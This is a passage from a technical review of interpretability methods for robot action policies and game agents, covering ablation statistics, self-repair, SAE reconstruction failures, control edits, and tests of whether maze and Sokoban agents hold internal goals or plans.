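Small samples can also hide large effects. If an ablated policy succeeds in all five rollouts, its true failure rate could still be as high as 45% (the upper 95% limit). With 20 successes out of 20 the limit is 14%, and with 60 out of 60 it is 5%. Noise may also account for some of the difference between models. SmolVLA succeeds in about 67% of unedited rollouts and OpenVLA-OFT in 95%, so chance alone will change SmolVLA's count more often and make exact null results rarer for SmolVLA.

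### Compensation inside the network

When an ablation removes one layer's contribution, later layers receive a different input and may offset the loss by changing their own outputs, which is known as *self-repair*. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz et al., 2023) measured self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter language model completing 1,209 factual statements. A layer's *direct effect* is what it adds to the score of the predicted word when every other layer's output stays fixed. Its *total effect* is how much the score changes when the layer is ablated and later layers respond. Without compensation, the total effect should be at least as large as the direct effect, but it was smaller for most layers and prompts.

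In some examples, ablating one attention layer made another, two layers later, contribute more. Late layers of a different type, which normally lower the score of the predicted word, also lowered it less. In the middle of the network, these two changes together restored about 70% of the lost score. McGrath and colleagues therefore warn against treating a component as unimportant because ablating it has little effect.

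The result left open whether the compensating parts switch on after the damage or are active all along. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue for the second. They studied four language models that judged statements true or false, and found one or two neurons in each that carried more than half of the verdict. They then varied the signal in those neurons in steps. A dose λ of 1 is the normal signal, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 replaces the signal with that of the opposite statement. For most later components, the contribution E to the verdict followed a straight line:

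E(λ) = own + γλ

Here "own" is the contribution that does not depend on the dosed neurons, and γ is a fixed slope. A component with a negative γ is a *counterweight*. It opposes the signal in the intact model and opposes it less when the signal weakens, which looks like repair. Of 81 components, 68 had a slope clearly different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 predicted the contributions at ½ and −½ with a median error of 9% of each component's range.

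Full ablation can't distinguish a counterweight that always offsets part of a component's effect from a backup that activates only when the component is gone, so testing intermediate strengths is worth the extra runs. Suppose a component's direct effect is to add 1 to a command. If a counterweight subtracts 70% of whatever the component adds, the net contribution is 0.3, and removing the component lowers the command by 0.3. If a backup instead adds 0.7 once the component is gone, removing the component also lowers the command by 0.3. But halving the component's signal lowers the command by only 0.15 with the counterweight, and by 0.5 with the backup, which is still inactive.

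The usual replacement values do not control the dose. Suppose a neuron's activation is 3 when the target is on the left and 1 when it is on the right. The midpoint is 2, so setting the activation to 2 gives a dose of 0 in both cases. Setting it to 0 gives a dose of −2 when the target is on the left and +2 when it is on the right. Zero ablation therefore pushes the network towards "right" in both cases, which is spoofing. In a rollout, the dose can also change from step to step because the activation being replaced keeps changing.

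The evidence for a single account is incomplete. Ahmad and colleagues confirmed the line only between the normal signal and its opposite, for one task and one output word. In the small language model GPT-2, they also examined a well-studied circuit that completes sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with the right name. Seven of the ten later components that their intervention could reach followed the line, all of them counterweights.

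*Conditional Co-Ablation* treats the backups in the same circuit as dormant. Removing the three main components lowered the model's preference for the right name by only 0.28, from a baseline of 2.57. Removing them along with eight known backups did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the separate effects. The paper proves that a perfectly dormant backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant component in every measurement that tests one component at a time in the intact model. Its method therefore ablates each candidate twice, once with the main components present and once with them removed, and ranks candidates by how much their effect grows. This identified the known backups far more reliably than scores from the intact model.

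After an ablation, holding a suspected backup component at the output it has in the intact network shows whether it was compensating. When *Conditional Co-Ablation* did this after removing the main components, the model's preference for the right name fell sharply. In a policy, the intact outputs have to come from an intact network running alongside the ablated one, as when restoring memory. Holding one later component at a time is best. Holding all of them also blocks the ablated component's normal influence, so a component that works only through later layers would appear to do nothing.

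These results come from language models that answer a single prompt, so the amount of self-repair in a robot policy could be quite different. The joint ablation in π0.5 is consistent with self-repair but does not identify a backup.

### Correction through the environment

Compensation inside the network happens before the policy outputs its action, so it also occurs when the policy runs on recorded observations. Correction through the environment takes at least one more observation or chunk, and how much of the error it removes depends on the loop gain.

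An open-loop test, which runs the ablated network on observations recorded from an unedited rollout, can show why an ablation left behavior unchanged. If later layers compensate fully, the network's commands match the original ones. If the policy normally corrects the error through the environment, the commands differ, because the recorded images never show the arm off course and the policy has nothing to correct.

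A small effect on replay can still matter in closed loop. *Imitation Policies Learn a Proprioceptive Anchor* (2026) tested how imitation policies respond to a constant 10 mm error in a reading. On recorded observations, the error had a reduced effect on the policies' actions, so they seemed partly protected. In closed loop, none of them kept that protection, and the policy that had looked most robust was the most fragile.

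The small loop x′ = x + u shows how this can happen. Let the policy be u = −k(x + e), where e is a constant reading error of 10 mm and k is 0.1. At a fixed state, the error changes the command by only 1 mm. But the arm stops moving only when x + e is zero, so it ends up 10 mm off course whatever the value of k. A smaller k only slows the drift. With k = 0.1, the arm is 8.8 mm off after 20 steps.

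Stable conditions can also make feedback look unnecessary. In *Privileged observations enable rapid and reliable policy discovery* (2025), an agent learned to change the drag on an object in a physical flow. Replaying its recorded actions five times without any observations gave about the same average drag as running the policy. The paper notes that this does not rule out a role for feedback, because the experimenters had stabilised the conditions and matched them between runs. Ablating the policy's entire input could also have left the average drag about the same.

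This is why the table includes a disturbance test. The experimenter pushes the arm by, say, 2 cm at the same moment in the ablated and intact rollouts and compares how quickly it returns in each. If the component helps to correct errors, ablating it should have a larger effect with the push than without it.

### When an accurate reconstruction stops the robot

When an ablation uses an SAE, the SAE's reconstruction error alone can make the policy fail, whichever feature is removed. Jin and colleagues tested their SAEs by replacing OpenVLA's activations with the SAE's reconstruction, without editing any feature. At layer 16, the reconstruction explained 99.9% of the variance in the activations, yet success fell from 68.0% to 0%. At layer 31, the last layer, it explained slightly less (99.5%), but success was higher, at 34.8%.

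Variance explained is a poor guide because it gives the most weight to whatever varies most. If one direction in the activations has a variance of 999 and another has a variance of 1, an SAE that loses the second direction still explains 99.9% of the variance, even if the action depends on that direction.

OpenVLA's output format makes small errors worse. It writes each action as seven tokens, each selecting one of 256 bins, so a slight change in an activation can move the choice to another bin. The failed rollouts typically ended in a stall. The policy output a command close to zero, the arm stayed still, the next image looked the same, and the policy repeated the command. One bad command was therefore enough to end the rollout, even if the policy would have behaved sensibly in most other states. An experimenter can check for this by restoring the intact network for a few steps, or nudging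 the arm, and seeing whether the modified policy resumes the task.

Grant and colleagues had the same problem with OpenVLA, where SAE reconstructions gave 0% success at every layer except the last. OpenVLA-OFT, which is the same size but outputs continuous commands, kept 80.1% success on average across its layers. They conclude that the form of the output decides whether SAEs work. The comparison supports this, but OpenVLA-OFT also outputs eight actions at a time, which may carry the arm out of a state where it would otherwise stall.

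### Averaging over the action chunk

An SAE can encode the activation for each action in a chunk separately (*per-token*), or encode the average over the chunk and write the reconstruction back to every position (*mean-pooled*). Grant and colleagues compared the two by running rollouts with the reconstructions replacing the original activations.

| Model | Unmodified | Per-token SAE | Per-token error | Mean-pooled SAE |
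|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 (action expert) | 89.9% | 81.3% | 0.018 | 3.3% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 95.4% | 80.1% | 0.072 | 7.3% |
| X-VLA | 95.2% | 50.6% | 0.008 | 80.4% |
| SmolVLA (action expert) | 67.3% | 67.2% | 0.002 | 66.4% |
| GR00T N1.5 (action part) | 83.9% | 80.0% | 0.010 | 82.6% |

The mean-pooled SAEs for π0.5 had an R² above 0.95, but this measures how well they reconstruct the average activation, and averaging has already removed the differences between positions. If all 50 positions in a chunk carry the same activation, the policy can hardly move from approaching the bowl to closing the gripper within that chunk. Even per-token error does not predict success, because X-VLA's error was nine times smaller than OpenVLA-OFT's and X-VLA lost three times as many points.

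Writing the reconstruction back with a residual-preserving edit removed the collapse in three other models. Grant and colleagues note that this would make no difference to per-token SAEs, which fits the formula

h′ₚ = hₚ + Dec(Enc(h̄)) − h̄

where hₚ is the activation at position p and h̄ is the average over positions. Each position keeps its difference from the average, and only the error in rebuilding the average remains. With mean-pooled SAEs, success rose from 0.0% to 73.3% in OpenVLA-OFT, from 2.0% to 82.0% in GR00T and from 3.3% to 100.0% in X-VLA.

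So replacing the activations outright caused most of the damage in those tests. But there was only one matched comparison per model, and the ones for X-VLA and GR00T were unusual, since mean-pooled replacement worked well on average in both models, according to the table. Grant and colleagues report no such test on π0.5, the model with the most severe collapse.

The scope of an edit can also cause a collapse. Zeroing the whole output of any one layer in GR00T's action part gave 0% success, as did zeroing that of any layer in X-VLA. A layer's output also includes what the earlier layers computed, so this edit removes far more than one layer's work. In SmolVLA, the test removed only what part of a layer added, and average success stayed between 19% and 77% across the LIBERO suites. Because the edits differed in scope, we can't tell from these results which model depends more on a single layer.

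### Why most highly ranked features in π0.5's action expert are fatal

Jin and colleagues ranked SAE features in three ways and then set the top ones to zero, one at a time. To find events, they identified moments where the arm's path changes shape and grouped those that recur across rollouts, such as a grasp or a release. Their *event-aligned* ranking scores features higher if their activity spikes or steps up or down at these events. The other two rankings are simpler and use average activity, either near the events or over the whole task. A fourth group contains random features that were active at least once and were not in the other three groups. The table gives the change in success in percentage points, as a range over four layers for π0.5.

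| Where | Unmodified success | Event-aligned | Most active near events | Most active overall | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, layer 31 | 68.0% | −19.2 | −4.2 | −4.5 | +0.7 |
| π0.5, vision-language part | about 97% | −0.7 to −2.7 | 0.0 to −2.2 | −0.2 to −2.8 | −0.3 to −1.0 |
| π0.5, action expert | 96.4% | −81.2 to −96.4 | −96.2 to −96.4 | −96.2 to −96.4 | −0.7 to −23.4 |

In OpenVLA, the event-aligned ranking shared only 5% of its features with each of the other rankings, and ablating its features did more than four times as much damage. This suggests that features tied to changes in movement matter more to the policy than features that are merely active.

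Ablating features in π0.5's action expert made the policy fail almost equally often, even when the features were chosen for quite different reasons. Most of the success rates are too close to zero to compare. The rankings used to choose the features also overlap, with the two based on average activity sharing 94% of their features and the event-aligned one sharing 44% with each of them.

The action expert may fail whenever an edit is large enough, whatever information the edit removes. This is a simpler explanation than one based on the features' function. Setting a feature to zero removes an amount proportional to its activity, and all three rankings favour large activations. Even the event-aligned score, which ignores a feature's constant level, ranks large spikes above small ones. A random feature that is active only occasionally receives a much smaller edit.

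Retraining the SAEs supports this reading. Jin and colleagues trained two more SAEs on the same layer from different random seeds and tested the top three features of each on new starting states. The average loss was between 67.0 and 88.7 points for every SAE. But when they matched features across SAEs by direction, at most two of the top five agreed. Some mismatch is normal because SAEs can split one direction into several features. Still, the collapse was much more reproducible than the list of features that caused it. Jin and colleagues interpret the result as broad sensitivity rather than a set of features for particular events.

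### Controls for a claim about function

Interpreting a feature's ablation requires a reconstruction-only run, in which the SAE is in place but no feature is edited. If the ablation method replaces activations with reconstructions, this run is the baseline. In OpenVLA's layer 31, an ablated policy with 30% success would be 38 points below the unmodified policy but only about 5 points below the reconstruction-only run. If the method keeps the part of the activation that the SAE missed, the baseline is the unmodified policy. The reconstruction-only run then shows how much of what the policy needs the SAE has captured.

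That check has to use the behaviour under study. X-VLA completed most tasks with mean-pooled reconstructions in its action part. But Grant and colleagues also repeated their test in which an edit replaces the missing instruction, this time in the part of the model that reads the instruction. The policy completed the chosen task in 54 of 90 rollouts through a per-token SAE, but in only 2 of 90 through a mean-pooled one.

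Random features are a fair comparison only if they are about as active as the selected ones and active at similar times. The comparison also needs more than a few of them. Jin and colleagues used three per layer in π0.5. At layer 11, the average change in success was −8.1 points, but ablating one feature lowered success by 24.9 points while ablating either of the other two had almost no effect.

A *norm-matched direction* controls for the size of the edit. The test that scaled a feature by 0.6 at layer 17 of π0.5's action expert used this control. Random directions make the control weaker, because changes along most directions in a network's activation space may have little effect on its output. Jin and colleagues also used the directions along which activations normally vary most, found by *principal component analysis* (PCA), and chose among them with the same event-aligned score.

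| Edit of equal size | Success | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.0% | 97.5 to 100.0 |
| Selected SAE feature | 77.0% | 74.0 to 80.0 |
| PCA direction | 79.5% | 78.5 to 80.0 |
| Single activation coordinate | 83.0% | 81.0 to 84.5 |
| Random direction | 89.0% | 86.0 to 91.5 |

Ablating the SAE feature did clearly more harm than ablating a random direction, but ablating the PCA direction did nearly as much. The result therefore supports the claim that the SAE feature's direction matters for the policy, though it is weak evidence that the SAE found a special unit.

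A stricter control matches the damage as well as the size. *Conditional Co-Ablation* searched 5,000 random sets of three components and kept the 16 that best matched the main components in depth, damage and change to the output. Removing these sets did not reveal the known backups, so the backups were specific to the circuit, not a general response to damage. The equivalent for a robot is to find an unrelated edit that lowers success equally and compare how the rollouts fail. If both edits make the arm shake until time runs out, the ablation does not support the feature's supposed role in grasping.

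*Off-target tasks* test whether the effect is limited to the behaviour in the claim. Jin and colleagues took 30 events per model from LIBERO-Long, selected the highest-scoring feature for each, and suppressed it both on the task that contained the event and on a different one. In OpenVLA, success fell by 17.8 points on the original task and 17.3 on the other. In π0.5's action expert, with features scaled to 0.7, it fell by 24.0 and 26.9 points. Success fell by similar amounts on both tasks in both models, so even the more selective ranking did not find features for particular tasks.

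The features could still control a particular movement. Most LIBERO-Long tasks involve reaching, grasping and placing, so suppressing a feature that closes the gripper would harm both the target and off-target tasks. Testing for such a feature requires an off-target task that doesn't use the movement. For example, suppressing a grasping feature should stop the robot from lifting a bowl but still let it push a plate or turn a stove knob with its gripper already closed.

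## Testing whether an internal goal or plan guides behaviour

A policy may represent a place it is heading for, or a turn it will take ten moves later, as well as reacting to its latest observation. Here, a *goal* is an internal representation of a place or outcome that the policy's actions lead to from many different states. A *plan* is an internal representation of particular future actions that affects what the policy does when it reaches those steps. A policy can have a goal without a plan, for example if at every square it works out the best next move towards a piece of cheese and stores nothing.

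Most of the evidence comes from game agents. In a maze or on a Sokoban board, an experimenter can list the possible routes in advance and check which one the agent takes.

### From decoding a plan to testing it

Bush and colleagues trained linear probes on the activations of DRC, an agent that plays Sokoban. For each square, one probe predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, and another predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Each probe could also predict "never". Probes trained on the agent's activations did far better than probes trained on the board, so the network had computed something about its own future moves. When the experimenters made the agent wait for five steps, the probes' predictions became more accurate during the wait.

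This does not show that the agent acts on the decoded moves. DRC also estimates its future reward, and it might predict its moves only for that purpose. A causal test takes six steps:

1. State the claim, including the times it covers. An example is "this activation stores the turn the agent will take at the junction eight moves away, and the agent uses it on arrival".
2. Predict what an edit will change and what it will leave alone. If the edit reverses that turn, the first seven moves should stay the same.
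3. Make the edit, and record how many steps it lasts.
4. Let the agent act on new observations until the episode ends.
5. Repeat with control edits, such as an equally large edit in a random direction and one that changes only the next action.
6. Change the starting square, the walls and the target, and make a new prediction each time.

The robot arm that replayed another task's commands went to the recorded place even after the object had moved, which shows why step 6 matters.

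### Claims based on saliency maps

Many claims about what agents aim for have rested on saliency maps instead of tests that change the agents' behaviour. A *saliency map* highlights the parts of an image that most affect a network's output, which researchers often find by blurring or masking small areas and recording how the output changes. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) searched 90 papers and found 46 claims about game agents that relied on such maps. Forty of the claims offered an explanation of the agent's behaviour, but only three came with further experimental evidence.

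A masked image may be one that the game could never produce, so Atrey and colleagues changed the game's state and used the game to render the new image. They tested three hypotheses they had formed by watching saliency maps while agents played.

The first experiment concerned Breakout, in which a player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy rows of bricks. Saliency maps often highlight a gap, or tunnel, through the bricks, and a popular explanation is that agents learn to aim at tunnels. If the highlighting reflected this aiming, it should move with the tunnel. When the experimenters shifted the bricks sideways, the highlighting weakened on one side of the screen and strengthened on the other, so its strength depended on where the tunnel was.

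The other two hypotheses concerned Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man. The maps highlighted the displayed score almost constantly. The experimenters reset the score, randomised it, froze it or made it count down while the agent played. These changes affected how much reward the agent collected in 1,000 steps, but the maps stayed nearly the same. The maps also seemed to highlight enemies near the player more than distant ones, but moving the enemies closer or further away had almost no effect on the highlighting, with correlations below 0.07 in absolute value.

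Of the three tests, only the score test measured behaviour over a whole rollout. The false scores kept appearing as the agent responded to new frames, so the test measured the sustained effect of editing the input. It showed that the agent's play depended on the displayed score, which a player can ignore. The other two tests measured only the saliency maps. A Breakout agent could still aim at tunnels even if its saliency map changed when the tunnel moved. The results therefore discredit the maps as evidence but do not refute the 46 published claims, which Atrey and colleagues did not test individually. They also warn that repeated changes to the game would work less well with recurrent agents, which can remember earlier events.

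### Removing one kind of information

Editing the network can test a claim about behaviour more directly, especially if the claim predicts a particular kind of failure. In 2020, researchers tried this with a CoinRun agent that had no memory and failed only about one level in 200. They had found directions in its activations that responded to particular hazards, such as buzzsaws or enemies moving left. To remove a direction v, they changed the next layer's weights so that it received h − v(v·h)/|v|², which is the activation h without its component along v.

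They ran each network on 10,000 levels and recorded what killed the agent.

| Network | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Buzzsaw direction removed | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Left-moving enemy direction removed | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |

Deaths rose mainly from the hazard in question, whereas a general disturbance to the network would have raised deaths of every kind. In the last row, deaths from right-moving enemies also rose, perhaps because enemies can change direction.

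The researchers also made the buzzsaws invisible to the original network, which then died on them in 32.2% of levels. The edit caused about 39% of the harm caused by this complete blindness, so the agent must have had other ways to detect buzzsaws.

An edit to the weights acts at every step, and the agent continued to receive new frames, so the table shows sustained effects. These effects are good evidence that the agent uses these directions to avoid hazards. They don't show whether it follows a plan, because an agent that just jumps whenever a buzzsaw is close would fail in the same way.

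### Moving the maze agent's target

An experimenter can test for a goal by trying to give the agent a new one. Mini and colleagues studied a layer halfway through their maze agent's network and found that the activity of 11 of its 128 channels tracked the position of the cheese. Each channel is a 16-by-16 grid that corresponds roughly to the layout of the maze.

They first measured fixed-state effects, using single forward passes at the *decision square*, where the routes to the cheese and to the top-right corner separate. In 200 mazes, they replaced the 11 channels' values with those from another maze. The most likely move changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The changes in that 11% could have occurred because the channels carry some other information, or because the copied values did not fit the rest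 of the maze.

Next, they set a single activation in channel 55 to +5.5 at a chosen position and kept it there as the agent moved and received a new image at each step. The edit had to be sustained because the network has no memory in which a brief edit could persist. The agent often went to the chosen area. In a maze with turns, getting there requires the same activation to favour "up" at one square and "right" at another, so a constant push in one direction could not explain the result. This is good evidence that the network treats the activation as a target, but it is not evidence of a plan, because the network can work out each move when it is needed.

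The redirection was only partial. For each target square, Mini and colleagues took the probabilities p₁, …, pₙ of the correct moves along the direct path and calculated

score = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

In 13-by-13 mazes without cheese, the average score was 0.647 for the edit to channel 55 and 0.695 for an edit to all 11 channels. These scores are easy to overrate, because an agent with a 0.647 probability of taking the right step each time would complete a 20-step path without a detour only about once in 6,000 attempts. At 0.695, it would do so about once in 1,400. The averages cover every square in the maze, and the edits worked much better than average for some targets and worse for others. Putting real cheese on a square attracted the agent more strongly than any of the edits, which suggests that other parts of the network also track the cheese.

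Mini and colleagues also computed a "cheese vector", the difference between the activations with and without cheese in the maze. Subtracting it made the agent much less likely to turn towards the cheese at the decision squares of 100 mazes, but adding it had no effect. A similar vector for the top-right corner made the agent more likely to turn towards the corner when added, but had no effect when subtracted. So neither vector could both strengthen and weaken the agent's pursuit of a goal. Testing only addition or only subtraction would not have shown this.

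### Editing the Sokoban agent's plan

Bush and colleagues also tried to change which route their agent planned. They designed 25 levels in which the agent could walk to the boxes by a short or long route, and 25 in which it could push the last box along a short or long route. They then rotated and reflected each level to produce 200 of each type. Without an edit, the agent takes the short route.

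The edit added the probes' vectors to the agent's memory. On squares along the short route, it added the vector for "never" at every step. On one square at the start of the long route, it added the vector for the direction that leads along that route, until the agent had stepped onto that square or pushed the box away. An edit counted as successful if the agent solved the level by the long route. As a control, Bush and colleagues used equally large vectors from untrained probes. The table gives the average success and standard deviation across five probes.

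| Level type | Vectors | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking | Trained | 94.6% ± 0.5 | 90.1% ± 1.9 | 98.8% ± 0.0 |
| Walking | Random | 33.7% ± 32.7 | 29.8% ± 36.8 | 27.8% ± 37.9 |
| Pushing | Trained | 56.2% ± 1.4 | 72.7% ± 1.1 | 80.6% ± 2.4 |
| Pushing | Random | 31.5% ± 13.9 | 30.9% ± 25.8 | 4.1% ± 5.4 |

The success rates for the random vectors vary widely around their averages. If five success rates have a mean of 27.8% and a standard deviation of 37.9 points, at least one of them must be about 70% or higher. So in the walking levels, at least one random vector sent the agent the long way most of the time. With only two routes available, anything that makes the short one less attractive will tend to send the agent the long way. The pushing levels at layer 3 give much stronger evidence, because none of the random vectors worked well there.

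The "never" vectors acted throughout the rollout while the agent updated its plan from each new board, so the success rates measure the effect of a sustained edit. They don't show how the edit worked. Suppose an agent has no plan and picks the most attractive open square at each step. If an edit made the short route unattractive at every step, this agent would walk the whole long route one move at a time. Its path would look the same as that of an agent following a plan created by the edit.

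Two details suggest that the agent follows a plan. The experimenters marked only one square of the long route, and the agent filled in the rest. In the examples they show, the moves decoded after four steps already followed the long route. A stronger test would be to make the edit once and then stop, or to change only the turn at a distant junction and check whether the earlier moves stay the same.

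### Channels that store future moves

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker et al., 2025) shows that another DRC agent's plan can be read without probes. The paper classifies 59 of the 96 channels in the agent's memory as *path channels*. If one of these is highly active at a square, the agent will later make a certain move there, such as pushing a box to the right. Some channels predict moves up to about 10 steps ahead, and others 10 to 50 steps ahead.

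One kind of test involved editing a group of channels at single steps, in 10,000 situations from normal play, to make the agent choose a different next move.

| Edited group | Agent took the intended move |
|---|---|
| Channels that send the next move to the output | 99.7% |
| Channels that mark the next move at the agent's square | 98.9% |
| Channels for future box moves | 86.3% |
| Channels for future agent moves | 53.2% |
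| Probe for box moves | 82.5% |
| Probe for agent moves | 20.7% |

These fixed-state effects are a poor guide to which channels hold a plan. The highest-scoring channels contain only the next move and feed directly into the output, so editing them is almost the same as editing the action. The channels for future agent moves score lower partly because they matter only when the agent is not pushing a box, and the test included moments when it was.

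In the second test, Taufeeque and colleagues let a channel keep what it could compute from the previous observation but erased any older information. They say this prevents the channel from storing a plan across steps, which implies that they repeated the edit throughout the level. Editing all 59 path channels this way reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6% relative to the unedited network, while editing the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%. Editing a random 37 of the path channels reduced it by 41.3%, so the number of channels edited doesn't fully explain the difference. These results show that the agent needs information it stored in the path channels earlier, but not that any particular stored move causes the matching move later.

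A third test comes closer to that. In one level, a box could reach its target by a path of 13 squares or one of 7. The experimenters wrote both paths into the agent's memory before the first step, leaving two squares of each unfinished. The agent settled on the longer path. When they left three squares of the long path unfinished but still two of the short one, it settled on the shorter path. This rules out the explanation that the agent always chooses the path with more squares already written into its memory.

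The edit was brief, and the agent could change its plan as soon as it processed the board, so this test measured a pulse effect. Of all these experiments, it gives the most direct evidence that a stored plan can determine a route many moves long, but it covers only one level.

Taufeeque and colleagues also used their account of the mechanism to improve the agent. DRC, which was trained on 10-by-10 boards, could solve zig-zag levels up to 15 by 15. On larger levels, its stored paths faded before they reached the target. Multiplying the weights that maintain the memory by 1.2 let it solve zig-zag levels up to 25 by 25. They had predicted that this sustained edit would help, and random damage to a network would rarely produce a predicted benefit.

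Four other agents trained from different random seeds had similar channels. The account doesn't explain when the agent switches from one box to another, or why moving the agent by a single square sometimes changes which plan it follows.

### How re-planning can erase a planted plan

DRC rebuilds its plan continually. The network receives the current board again at every step, and learned filters called *plan-extension kernels* lengthen paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Walls add negative values, which spread back along a path and delete it. If two directions compete at one square, the stronger suppresses the weaker. When the agent or a box moves, its new position removes the move it has just made from the plan.

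Taufeeque and colleagues tested the deletion step by turning the negative values at obstacles positive. When a path was about to lose more than half its strength, this change prevented the loss in 85.1% of cases for the long-range channels and 48.9% for the short-range ones.

A planted plan has to survive all of this until the agent reaches the relevant square. Let m be the network's preference between two routes, positive for the planted one and negative for the one the board favours. Suppose 60% of the preference carries over at each step and the board adds −0.4:

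m′ = 0.6m − 0.4

If the experimenter plants a plan by setting m to 1, m falls to 0.2 after one step and −0.28 after two. If the junction is five steps away, this brief edit doesn't change the agent's usual route, even though m decides the turn. If the experimenter also adds 0.5 at every step, m settles at 0.25 and the agent takes the planted route.

Competition between directions can instead preserve a plan. In the loop m′ = tanh(2m − 0.3), a preference m set to 0.5 grows to about 0.9 and stays there, while one set to 0.2 turns negative within two steps. A brief edit therefore has a lasting effect only if its strength exceeds a threshold.

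An agent may use plans even if a brief edit to its plan doesn't change its behaviour, and it may not have stored the planted moves if the edit works only when repeated. The experimenter can decode the plan after every step to see when the planted moves disappear, or plant them shortly before the junction. Testing on a level with two equally good routes also helps, because the network then gains nothing by replacing the planted route with the other one.

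It also matters which part of the agent's memory a plan is written to. DRC's memory has two parts, and the agent that Taufeeque and colleagues studied relied mainly on one of them. Replacing that part with its average at the start of every step left the agent unable to solve any level, while doing the same to the other part lowered performance by only 21%. A plan written to the part the agent relies on less could vanish even if the board supported it.

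### Two goals that look the same

Behaviour from some starting states can't distinguish two goals at all. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, trained agents to find cheese on an 11-by-11 grid, with the cheese always in the top-left corner in some episodes and anywhere on the grid in the others. The agents went through three phases:

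- In phase 1, the agent moves up or left at random, whatever it observes.
- In phase 2, it goes to the top-left corner by a shortest path, passing through the cheese if it can.
- In phase 3, it goes straight to the cheese, wherever that is.

If the agent starts below and to the right of the cheese, the policies of phases 2 and 3 both reach the cheese by a shortest path, so an experimenter who tested only such starts could not tell which goal the agent had.

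Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Agents with Susceptibilities*, looked for differences inside the network on the same task. Their main method does not edit activations during a rollout. It samples many small variations of the trained weights, favouring those with low *regret*, which is the gap between the best possible average return and the actual one. The *susceptibility* of a component to a starting state is, roughly,

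χ = −Cov(extra regret from varying the component, change in regret when the starting state becomes more common)

Training more on that starting state would make the component's part of the solution more complex if the value is positive and simpler if it is negative.

At the start of phase 3, the agents already went to the cheese from every starting state. But the susceptibilities of the states that the old corner policy could handle were still clearly different from those of the rest. Elliott and colleagues suggest that the network kept a simple routine from phase 2 for those states and added a more complex one for the others. Over the rest of phase 3, the spread of the susceptibilities shrank about sevenfold, while behaviour hardly changed.

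A match between the directions that stand out and the states an old policy could handle is better evidence of an old goal than a separate group of starting states alone. In 79% of 101 training runs where the cheese was equally likely to be anywhere throughout training, one or two directions stood out in a similar way, even though these agents had no reason to learn the corner policy first. Those directions varied from run to run, whereas in agents that had learned the corner policy, the directions matched the states that policy could handle.

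Elliott and colleagues also tested an effect on training. During phase 1, the susceptibilities had identified a few starting states in which the cheese was next to the top-left corner and the agent was on the edge of the grid on the other side of it. When the experimenters banned these states from training, 67 of 100 agents reached phase 3, compared with 89 of 100 when they banned other states and 96 of 105 with no ban. This is a causal effect on what the agent learns, whereas the fixed-state, pulse and sustained effects concern an agent that has finished learning. As a check, they also used activation steering and found that agents were on average harder to steer away from the directions that the susceptibilities had identified.

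### Powers's test for the controlled variable

Experimenters can also use an agent's behaviour during a run to test which of two goals it has. From the 1950s, William T. Powers applied engineering control theory to living things and developed a test for what an organism controls. The experimenter guesses which variable the organism controls, disturbs it gently and predicts how far it would move if the organism did not change its actions. If the organism changes its actions so that the variable hardly moves, it probably controls that variable or something closely tied to it. If the variable moves as far as predicted, the guess was wrong and the experimenter tries another. In an ordinary ablation, resistance to disturbance hides a component's effect, but this test uses that resistance as evidence of what is being controlled.

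The result can be written as a number:

r = 1 − (actual change in the variable) / (change predicted without a response)

The maze agent might be heading for the cheese or for the top-right corner. Before it reaches the decision square, the experimenter moves the cheese to a square 12 steps from its old position. An agent that continued to the old position would finish 12 steps from the cheese, giving r = 0. Finishing three steps away would give r = 0.75, and reaching the cheese would give r = 1. An agent heading for the corner would not change its route.

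| Disturbance | Agent heading for the cheese | Agent heading for the corner |
|---|---|---|
| Put the agent back five squares on the shared part of the route | Repeats the route | Repeats the route |
| Move the cheese to a different branch | Follows the cheese | Keeps its route |
| Rebuild the walls so that the reachable top-right point moves | Keeps its route if the way to the cheese is open | Follows the corner |

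The first disturbance changes the distance to both targets and the agent corrects both, so we can't use it to tell the targets apart. Each of the other two disturbances affects only one target.

The answer may differ between mazes. Mini and colleagues recorded 5,239 runs in which the agent had to choose between the cheese and the corner, and it reached the cheese in about 71% of them. Three distances between the cheese, the decision square and the corner predicted its choice with 82.4% accuracy. The agent was more likely to choose the cheese when the straight-line distance to it was short. Moving the cheese nearer could therefore switch the agent's goal instead of revealing it. The experimenter should keep that distance constant at first, then repeat the test at other distances and report r for each.

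In the gridworld, the phase-1 agent moves up or left without using its observations, and the edges of the grid stop it. If someone pushes it three squares to the right, it still ends up in the top-left corner, so r = 1 for the distance to the corner. But the agent hasn't corrected for the push, because it chose its moves in the same way before and after. The experimenter needs to check that the actions changed, and that the correction disappears when the agent can't observe the disturbance.

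The phase-2 agent passes through the cheese if the cheese is on a shortest path to the corner. Moving the cheese to another square on a shortest path makes the agent change its route to reach it, which looks like a cheese-seeking goal. But when the cheese is moved below the agent, the agent leaves it behind, which shows that the corner matters more than the cheese.

The test identifies a variable but not the part of the network responsible, and an agent can correct a disturbance without having a plan. The test also works badly when a disturbance is irreversible, such as when a box in Sokoban gets stuck in a corner.

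Combining it with an edit removes the first of these limits. In the maze, the experimenter could move the cheese while holding the 11 cheese-tracking channels at their values from before the move. If r for the cheese then falls towards zero, and the agent still follows changes to the corner, the channels supply the position the agent uses to find the cheese. If r stays high, the other cheese-tracking parts of the network are enough for the agent to track it.

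### What a claim about a goal or plan requires

| Claim | Result that supports it | Result that leaves it open |
|---|---|---|
| The agent uses this information | Removing it causes the predicted kind of failure and few others | An equally large random edit causes the same failures |
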